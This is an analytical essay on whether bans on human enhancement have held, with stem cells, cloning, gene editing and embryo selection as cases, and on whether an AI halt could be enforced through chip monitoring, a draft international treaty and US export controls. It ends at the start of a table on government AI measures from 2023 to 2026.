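In *Transhumanism*, a 2004 essay for *Foreign Policy*, Fukuyama attacked the movement that wants to use technology to overcome people's biological limits. He argued that equal rights rest on an essence that all people share, and that transhumanists would modify it. Nick Bostrom objected on moral grounds in a reply, also titled *Transhumanism* (2004). He found three assumptions in the argument: that a unique human essence exists, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. He doubted the first.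 Against the second, he wrote that nobody would deny moral standing to a conscious visitor from space because she lacked a human essence. If "essence" means something as broad as the capacity for moral agency, the second assumption becomes defensible but the third fails, because a better memory or a longer life does not remove that capacity.

I think most readers would agree that Bostrom makes the stronger argument in this exchange, but it leaves open whether a ban would work. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as wanting individuals to have broad discretion over enhancement, which is again a claim about what governments should do. Fukuyama's essay more directly addresses what they can do. He asked, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" This is Vinge's argument about competition, though Fukuyama wanted regulation.

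### Stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue in the body, but scientists destroy an embryo to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, only about twenty of which proved usable. Laboratories could still use private or state money for research on new lines.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that these limits had hastened work on alternatives, and that it was hard to say they had significantly affected cell therapy. In 2012, the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American research on human embryonic stem cells had run 35 to 40% below the level they would have expected without the limits. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners later made up much of it.

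Kurzweil was right about a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and a year later his and other groups did the same with human cells. But Yamanaka chose the genes from those active in mouse embryonic stem cells, so his method depended on the kind of research it was supposed to replace.

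The limits therefore slowed one country by only about two years. President Barack Obama lifted them in 2009. By the end of 2025, the FDA had approved no treatments made from embryonic stem cells. The slowdown explains very little of that. Researchers had to learn how to turn the cells into the right tissue, keep them from forming tumours, and stop the patient's immune system from destroying them.

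### Cloning

A clone is a genetic copy of an existing person or animal. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. Fukuyama thought in 2002 that the world was moving rapidly towards a global ban. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, which 34 countries voted against, and the United States still has no federal law on human cloning. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have cloned a person but never allowed a genetic test.

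Biological difficulty probably did more than regulation to prevent human cloning at first. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, and Chinese scientists did not clone monkeys by the same method until 2018, when they transferred 79 embryos to get two living babies. No doctor could offer a human patient such low odds, and few patients would accept them. Stock also observed that a clone has limited appeal because it is a delayed identical twin.

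Cloning has since become reliable enough to sell to pet owners, at about $50,000 for a dog. A reckless clinic with many surrogate mothers might now be able to clone a person, so the bans and doctors' disapproval perhaps matter more than they did in 2002. But so few people want a clone that cloning is poor evidence about technologies people do want.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade this work, and He Jiankui had forged the ethics papers. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. According to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*,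 published in April 2026, these three are still the only known gene-edited children.

The rules did not prevent He's experiment, because he deceived the hospitals and colleagues they relied on, but they may well have prevented others. The editing tool he used, CRISPR, is cheap and common, yet in eight years nobody is known to have repeated what he did. In a 2020 survey of policies, Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. One such rule, a Council of Europe statement that people have a right to inherit genes that nobody has artificially changed, has lasted even though Kurzweil mocked it as a restriction posing as a right.

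The United States controls heritable editing indirectly. A company needs the FDA's permission to test a new medical technology on people, and federal law prohibits the agency from accepting any application that involves heritable edits, as the law professor I. Glenn Cohen explained in a Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review in 2025. Congress has to renew the prohibition every year. Companies may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money.

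Most couples have little reason to want embryo editing, because they can screen their embryos and choose an unaffected one. If both parents carry one copy of the gene for a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. The chance that five embryos all inherit it is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. If one parent has a single copy of the gene for a dominant disease, the chance is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Only a few couples, such as two people with cystic fibrosis, cannot have an unaffected child this way. Enhancement would create a far bigger market for editing, but intelligence depends on thousands of genes with tiny effects, and editing even one gene in an embryo can miss some cells or damage DNA elsewhere.

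Investors have become interested anyway. Undark (2026) described a meeting at the Lighthaven conference centre in California as a sign that the commercial push was accelerating, and named three companies with ambitions in the field: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. NPR (2025) reported that Chase Denecke, Bootstrap's chief executive, hoped to "expand people's conception of what biotech is actually good for". His company planned to start human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it might avoid American rules.

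Bootstrap stopped work in late 2025, before it got that far, because Denecke could not interest enough investors, he told WIRED. Manhattan Genomics closed after about four months in a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive had raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That is enough for several years of laboratory work but very little compared with what companies spend on AI. The ban is one likely reason for the low funding, since a start-up that cannot legally sell its product in its home market is hard to invest in.

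The consensus among scientists may be weakening. In 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. But in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in 2026, a columnist reported starting to hear from scientists who favour a more liberal approach, most of them too timid to say so in public. Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that in June 2026 researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, when a successful change can reach every cell of the body. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson responded to such developments by asking for credible international oversight before the technology reaches clinics (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). He Jiankui has gone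 "from repentant to defiant", in the words of Stein (2025), and vows to resume his work.

### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, tests a few cells from each embryo, and lets the parents decide which to implant, without changing any genes. US law hardly restricts what clinics may test for, and by the early 2020s American clinics were running some kind of genetic test in roughly half of all IVF cycles, mostly to look for missing or extra chromosomes.

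Some companies now sell predictions of ordinary traits. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics announced a $5,999 service that covered intelligence, longevity, baldness and left-handedness, which Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* called more hype than science. A short calculation shows how little such a service can do at present. If a genetic score explains a share R² of the variation in a trait across the population, about half of that variation exists among siblings. The expected gain from implanting the best-scoring of n embryos instead of a random one is then

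gain = c × σ × √(R²/2),

where σ is the trait's standard deviation and c is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For IQ, σ is 15. Suppose R² is 10%, which is generous. With five embryos c is about 1.16 and the gain is 3.9 points. Ten embryos give 5.2 points, and a hundred, far more than any couple could produce by normal IVF, give 8.4. No regulator is responsible for those numbers.

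Stock's predictions partly came true where governments forbade selection. German patients kept travelling abroad, and in 2011 the German parliament allowed screening for serious hereditary diseases. Britain does not let clinics choose embryos by scores for intelligence, but some British couples have asked their clinics for the raw genetic data and sent it to an American company. Both bans probably reduced the number of people who selected embryos, since travel and foreign laboratories cost money.

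Sex selection is a harder test because many more people wanted it. Fukuyama's best example was South Korea, where at one point 122 boys were born for every 100 girls. The government began to enforce its existing law against sex selection, suspending some doctors' licences, and the ratio moved back towards normal. But demographers attribute much of this change to a decline in Koreans' preference for sons as the country grew richer. Sex selection had long been illegal in China too, as Stock pointed out, but cheap ultrasound machines were everywhere and a doctor could tell parents the sex with a nod. The ratio there was 117 and kept rising for several more years.

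### Implants in the brain

Kurzweil's human route to superintelligence involves altering the brain, and regulators have long allowed medical implants there. More than a million people have received cochlear implants for deafness, and well over 150,000 have electrodes that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Devices that read a person's intentions from the brain are much rarer. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had taken part in trials of such implants by the end of 2023. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had 21 trial participants in January 2026.

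The FDA delayed Neuralink's human trial by about a year. According to Reuters, it rejected the company's application in early 2022 over concerns that included the battery and the risk that the implant's tiny wires would move in the brain. It approved the trial in May 2023. At least one of its concerns turned out to be justified. Within weeks of the first operation, in January 2024, most of the wires had pulled out of the patient's brain tissue, and engineers had to rewrite the software to get the device working well again.

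Current brain implants let paralysed people move a cursor or type, but they are no use to someone who already has working hands. Nobody yet knows how to build an implant that would make a healthy person more intelligent. If someone developed one, the government could stop it through the FDA's ordinary procedure, because the device would need a surgeon, a hospital and years of follow-up.

### Treatments sold elsewhere

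Stock's prediction that people would travel for forbidden treatments has held up well. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, helped a couple have a son using a technique that combines the mother's DNA with healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) from another woman's egg. American rules blocked the procedure, so he transferred the embryo in Mexico. Britain legalised the technique in 2015 under strict licensing, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through it. The American ban has therefore kept a working treatment out of American clinics for over a decade but has not stopped its use abroad.

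In Próspera, a business zone on a Honduran island with its own regulations, a company called Minicircle has sold a gene therapy for about $25,000 that it hopes will slow ageing. No controlled trial has shown that it does. The absence of any clear success in places like Próspera suggests that regulation is not the main thing keeping people from much longer lives. If it were, some customers there should by now be unusually old or vigorous. But a few years may be too short to tell, and such places lack the money and laboratories of a large pharmaceutical company.

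People can also get unapproved treatments without going abroad. The bioethicist Leigh Turner counted 2,754 American clinics in 2021 that offered stem-cell treatments, nearly all without FDA approval. Scientific societies had warned against these treatments for years.

### Living past 100

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that expected lifespan would rise to "over one hundred" by 2019. The blog Future and Cosmos compared this prediction with the American figures. According to US government statistics, life expectancy at birth rose from 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.8 in 2019, a gain of about two years rather than the more than 23 he forecast. Even in Japan, one of the longest-lived countries, it was about 84.

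Raising life expectancy from 78.8 to 100 would be extremely hard because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would give everyone the risk of someone eight years younger, which would add about eight years to life expectancy. Gaining 21.2 years would take 2.65 halvings (21.2/8), so medicine would have to cut the risk of death at every age to about a sixth (1/2^2.65) of what it was. A complete cure for cancer would add only around three years, because most of the survivors would die of something else fairly soon.

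Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 had still not come true by 2024, when American life expectancy was 79.0. He might argue that FDA approval delays new treatments by five to ten years, but a five-year delay would not explain the failure. Regulation was not the obstacle in one of the best-known attempts to test a drug against ageing itself. In 2015 the FDA accepted the idea of a large trial of metformin, an old diabetes drug. Ten years later the organisers still lacked the money to run it, since nobody can earn much from a drug whose patent has expired.

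His forecast of medical nanorobots is almost as bad. "In the 2020s we will routinely have nanobots in our bloodstream," he wrote in 2005, predicting that they would keep people healthy and augment their minds. Three years of the decade remain. In 2024 a group in Barcelona used tiny self-propelled particles to shrink bladder tumours in mice, which is promising, but these particles are far from robots that can repair cells or communicate with neurons. Nobody has built such a robot for regulators to approve or reject.

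Kurzweil also expects that each year of medical research will eventually add more than a year to people's remaining lives. In the early 2000s he thought this was about ten years away. American life expectancy rose by about 0.17 years per year from 2001 to 2011, a sixth of the necessary pace, and by about 0.02 years per year from 2011 to 2024. He now expects the change around the early 2030s, and *Ray Kurzweil* quotes him as saying that it "will solve aging as we know it". AI may speed up medical research enough to prove him right eventually, but the trend so far does not support his prediction.

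### When bans have held

Bans on altering human biology seem to have held best where few people wanted what was banned and the medical profession agreed with the law. The entries below are rough judgments.

| | Demand | Professional support for the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reproductive cloning** | Very small | Strong | No confirmed case |
| **Heritable gene editing** | Small but growing | Strong, perhaps weakening | Three known children |
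| **US limits on stem-cell funding** | High among researchers | Weak | Slowed for about two years |
| **Embryo screening in Germany** | Moderate | Divided | Patients travelled, then parliament relaxed the ban |
| **Sex selection in China** | High | Weak | Widespread evasion |
| **Unapproved stem-cell clinics in the US** | High | Strong among scientists | Thousands of clinics |

The clinics fit the generalisation least well. Scientists strongly disapproved of them, but doctors could open them without scientists' help, and the FDA seldom acted. Professional norms seem to work when a procedure cannot go ahead without the people who hold them. Gene editing needs embryologists and a fertility clinic, all of which could lose their licences. Similarly, ethics committees were able to block deliberate infection in covid vaccine trials because researchers needed their approval.

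A ban on something few people want arguably proves little about Kurzweil's claim, which concerns technologies that people do want. He and Stock have some good evidence for that claim. The law mostly failed where a procedure was cheap, worked well and met a strong desire, as ultrasound did for Chinese parents who wanted a son. But governments have never tried to stop a safe and powerful enhancement, because none has been developed yet. If editing embryos for intelligence ever works, Fukuyama expected countries to feel pressure to match their rivals, and the present bans have not yet been tested under that pressure.

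Governments would at least have time to consider rules on embryo editing, because a child born from an embryo edited in early 2027 would not turn 18 until 2045, the year for which Kurzweil predicts the singularity.

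## Whether a halt could be enforced through computer chips

Bans on altering human biology have held best where the work required embryologists or surgeons, who could lose their licences. AI researchers don't need a licence, but they need chips, so most proposals for slowing or stopping AI start with chips.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them use about 150 megawatts, as much as some 120,000 American homes. A data centre that size would be very hard to hide from satellites or the local power company.

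Very few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors they contain. ASML in the Netherlands alone makes a machine that TSMC needs to produce these processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could cover most of the world's production by watching a few factories.

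Monitoring the chips would also help a government that wanted to slow or steer AI rather than halt it. Barnett points out that all three require largely the same capabilities, because officials have to know what developers are training.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. They have drafted a complete treaty to prevent this, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. It would work as follows:

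1. The United States and China set up an executive council, which other states might join later, and a technical body to run the system from day to day. The council acts only by consensus, and either government can veto what the technical body does.
2. Every member bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers have to submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.
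3. Within 120 days, each member finds every group of linked chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip of 2023, and brings it into a registered data centre. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are.
4. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. Factories that they cannot monitor stop making AI chips, and members generally refuse to sell chips to non-members.
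5. Inspectors use cameras, measurements of power consumption and eventually devices inside the chips to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. People can go on using existing models. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
6. Members ban or supervise research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that would lead to better AI chips. Officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work.
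7. A member that suspects a hidden project can ask for an inspection. If the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Each country accepts up to 20 of these inspections a year. Members also share intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers.
8. Against a state that persists in building superintelligence, whether or not it has joined, members start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort they may use cyberattacks, seize chips or launch military strikes. A state that leaves the treaty gives a year's notice and hands over its chips or disables them.

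The limits on chips and on training complement each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would accidentally exceed the chip limit.

The ban on training starts at a low level of computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by outside estimates the largest training runs of 2025 used several hundred times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expect better methods to get more capability from each operation.

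The council's requirement for consensus seriously weakens the inspection clause. China and the United States, the two states that most need to reassure each other, would be the only ones that could refuse to let inspectors into their own suspected sites, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed action over biological weapons. A refusal would at least warn the other side, and the draft lets both governments keep spying on each other.

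Another problem is that the draft lets people keep running existing models, and this has become more serious since Scher and colleagues wrote it. In August 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much by themselves to advance superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic's models were already speeding up its research considerably. Under a ban on new training, people could still use those models for AI research. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check what people were using AI for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

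Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but everyone else continued, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty, so they also describe smaller steps that could lead to one. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these steps.

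### American export controls

Nobody has tried a treaty like this, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China. The first rules covered chips above a certain performance and connection speed, along with equipment for making them. Nvidia soon brought out versions with slower connections that it could still sell to Chinese customers. A year after the first rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted most of these versions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that further updates were expected at least once a year.

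*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to the high-speed memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some advanced AI models.

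The Trump administration loosened the controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion framework. That November it suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates (Federal Register, 2025), and it has since prolonged the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell China the Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Exporters had to show that the sales would not make American customers wait longer, and that shipments to China would be at most half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips.

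Later in 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, closing a gap through which Chinese companies could buy chips for data centres outside China. The gap had opened a year earlier, when the administration decided not to enforce the diffusion framework. In the new guidance, BIS (2026) explained that the licence requirement for these sales was older than the framework and had stayed in force. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

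Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without owning any. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. That many chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, so the American rule is much looser than the treaty would be. The rule also withdrew most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights.

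The rule took effect within days of its announcement. The Commerce Department used a 2018 law to skip the usual public comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also began requiring licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate that $12.58 billion of cloud business had been delayed or cancelled by early December.

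So a government with the necessary legal powers can act within days of deciding to, but the decision itself took much longer. The Information titled its report on one rule *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over selling chips abroad.

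### Smuggled chips and the Chinese lag

Estimates of how many restricted chips reached China vary widely. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI gives a much larger figure from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which has tracked restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be about a million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and one company, Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China.

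Losses on this scale would be worse for a halt than for export controls. A government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate a leak if it has many more chips itself. But Scher and colleagues argue that under a ban on superintelligence, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Anyone who gathered 100,000 H100s in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

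Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American leaders. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with the gap varying from 4 to 14 months. The gap was wide after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It was much narrower in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, about four months after OpenAI first showed a comparable "reasoning" model. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

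The gap between American and Chinese developers narrowed after the chip controls began in October 2022 but did not close. The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one knows how Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted. They might have caught up or gone ahead. But some gap might also have remained without the controls, since American companies were already ahead and have had more money and experience.

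There is better evidence that the controls made chips scarce for Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies would also have had less reason to rent computers in Malaysia, or to pay smugglers, if they could have bought the same chips at home. But some of China's best-known successes came before the rules had much effect. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it built R1 on, with 2,048 chips of a kind Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023.

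Export controls may also have encouraged China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Beijing had wanted one for years, so it is hard to say how much difference the controls made. Whatever the cause, such an industry would make a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more factories to watch.

The controls are an imperfect test of whether the draft treaty could be enforced. China's government has no reason to help enforce them, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to find its own chips and let American inspectors confirm the results. But officials enforcing the controls only have to keep new chips out of certain hands, which is easier than what a treaty would require. They would then have to find nearly all existing chips, including those that smugglers moved without leaving records.

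### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, lists fifteen developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
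| **Limits on training** | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training | Developers learn to train models across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| **Dangerous models** | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one that can run without human help gets loose | | |
| **Politics** | | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change for the worse | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

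All five developments in the first column concern knowledge or software. Governments might be able to collect chips that have spread too widely, but they cannot make people forget a method. A developer also cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the largest publicly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training such a model may take 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

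Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm itself or could substantially help build one that would. By the second test, somebody may already have trained such a model, since Anthropic's systems now do a good deal of the company's research. Barnett does not specify how much help is too much, and he thinks nobody can. He worries most that governments will pass a point of no return without noticing, so he wants them to act before they are sure.

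The ratings are Barnett's judgments alone, and he attaches no probabilities to them. Some of the developments are speculative, such as a new kind of AI that needs little computing power. "Reversible" may also be too hopeful a word for refusing inspections, since the superpowers took four decades to let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. Such a delay would matter because, as Barnett argues, if states refuse inspections, research limits may fail and someone may train a dangerous model, and both would be much harder to undo than the refusal.

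Barnett's proposals would leave AI companies free to carry on for now:

- Governments should find out where the world's AI chips are and require new ones to carry tamper-resistant devices that confirm their location.
- Small customers should rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- Governments should keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later.
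- Developers should report what their models can do, how many chips they have and any serious incidents.
- The United States and China should start exchanging information, for example about the location of their large data centres.

Most of this is monitoring, and Barnett expects its cost to be fairly small compared with the harm of having no choice later. But Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop monitoring devices that a determined state could not defeat, plus more time to put them into chips. Many forecasters now expect AGI in about that time.

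### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

The improvement of algorithms is the easiest of the irreversible developments to put into numbers. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose that training a certain model takes N₀ chips today and that the number falls r-fold a year. After t years it takes

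N = N₀/rᵗ

chips, so the number comes down to N after

t = ln(N₀/N)/ln r

years. The table shows the results for a model that takes 100,000 chips today. The second column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find that many chips.

| Chips needed | Ease of finding them | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
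| 1,000 | Unclear | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | No monitoring required | 8 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |

These figures assume that each run takes as long as before and that chips do not improve. If each chip also became 1.4 times as fast every year, then at the slowest rate of progress 1,000 chips would be enough after 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

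A law that fixes a limit in FLOP permits more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient, unless legislators lower the limit. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, then in four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 81 times as much compute to train today. If it improves 10-fold a year, the model would be one that takes 10,000 times as much.

Officials could keep lowering the limit, and the draft treaty lets them do so quickly. But each reduction would cover more people doing nothing dangerous. If the limit of 16 unmonitored chips were lowered to match 3-fold progress a year, it would drop below a single H100 after two and a half years. At 60-fold a year, this would take eight months. Inspections would then extend to university departments and small businesses, and eventually to home computers.

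This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware. If their rules cut the rate of progress from 3-fold to 1.2-fold a year, the wait until 1,000 chips were enough would rise from about 4 years to 25.

A limit on computing power might slow progress in algorithms even without a ban on research. The estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold come from years when companies spent billions of dollars on large experiments, and a halt would end most of those experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also reported in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only when developers train at a large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If so, small unmonitored groups of chips would become dangerous later than the table suggests. But AI systems that do research could speed up progress, because they can look for better methods without training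 a new model.

The same arithmetic may help to explain why export controls have not produced a wider gap. A developer with the same methods as its rival but a tenth of the chips must wait until the number of chips needed for a given capability falls tenfold. That takes about two years if the number falls 3-fold a year, and about seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. Even a severe chip shortage therefore gives the rival only a limited lead if methods spread quickly.

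### Whether it would take a totalitarian state

Kurzweil thought only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the acceleration of technology. The draft treaty would be much milder for most people, at least at first. They could keep their computers and keep using existing AI models, but no better models would be released. Companies could still develop AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Owners of large data centres would have to accept resident inspectors, as owners of American nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses already do.

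AI researchers would lose much more. The draft forbids them to carry out, publish, teach or fund prohibited research. Their own government would track their employment, and officials from a rival power could interview them. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, but around 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge. The draft leaves penalties to each state. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence, at humanity's expense, as a crime against humanity.

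American courts might strike down such limits, since the ruling in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case held that code is speech. Scher and colleagues cite the law on nuclear secrets as a precedent because it makes some information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether that law is constitutional. The government tried to use it in 1979 to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

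Governments could abuse these powers at home. Police searching for hidden chips would have a reason to enter almost any building with enough electricity, and a register of researchers could help a state intimidate them. Citizens would have less protection in China, where the courts answer to the ruling party. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, which would include military ones. A government might therefore stop private research while continuing its own in secret.

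The United States and China would also gain power over everyone else. They would decide who joined the council, who could buy chipmaking equipment, and which training runs went ahead. A state could attack another country's data centre and claim it was preventing superintelligence. The draft forbids members from using such attacks as a pretext for conquest and asks the council to review each one. But since the council acts by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's vote.

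Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several states would reduce the risk.

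A related reply appears in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It compares a ban on superintelligence to nuclear arms treaties, which did not make their members totalitarian. It argues that a ban would not need to be especially invasive if it began now, while advanced AI still needs so many chips. But it concedes that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving.

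Critics take that last point as the main objection. Matthew Barnett (not the author of *The Closing Window*), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would eventually need something like a worldwide police state, because the hardware and knowledge needed to break it would become ever more common. Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that the treaty would concentrate power to prevent a danger they doubt, since they do not expect superintelligence to give anyone sudden control of the world.

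The two sides nearly agree on the facts about hardware. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might be impossible. Kurzweil's claim looks wrong for a halt that starts soon and lasts only a few years, since inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of large buildings. It becomes more plausible if the halt lasts for decades, which Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

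The plausibility of enforcing a halt through chips depends mainly on how much limits on research slow the improvement of algorithms. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would fit within the 16-chip exemption after eight years, and governments would have to either monitor ordinary computers or give up the ban. If the limits held progress to 1.2-fold a year, that would take about 48 years. Governments could leave people's computers alone during that time, but they would have to control what several thousand researchers, and perhaps many more, may study and publish.

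## What governments did about AI from 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2026, governments mostly monitored AI companies by making them report on their work, or steered them by asking them to take more care. They rarely slowed a company down, and the clearest case of stopping one lasted less than three weeks. No government has tried a halt like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

The table shows how long the main measures took. For laws, the count runs from the first formal proposal.

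| Measure | Kind of control | Start | Effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
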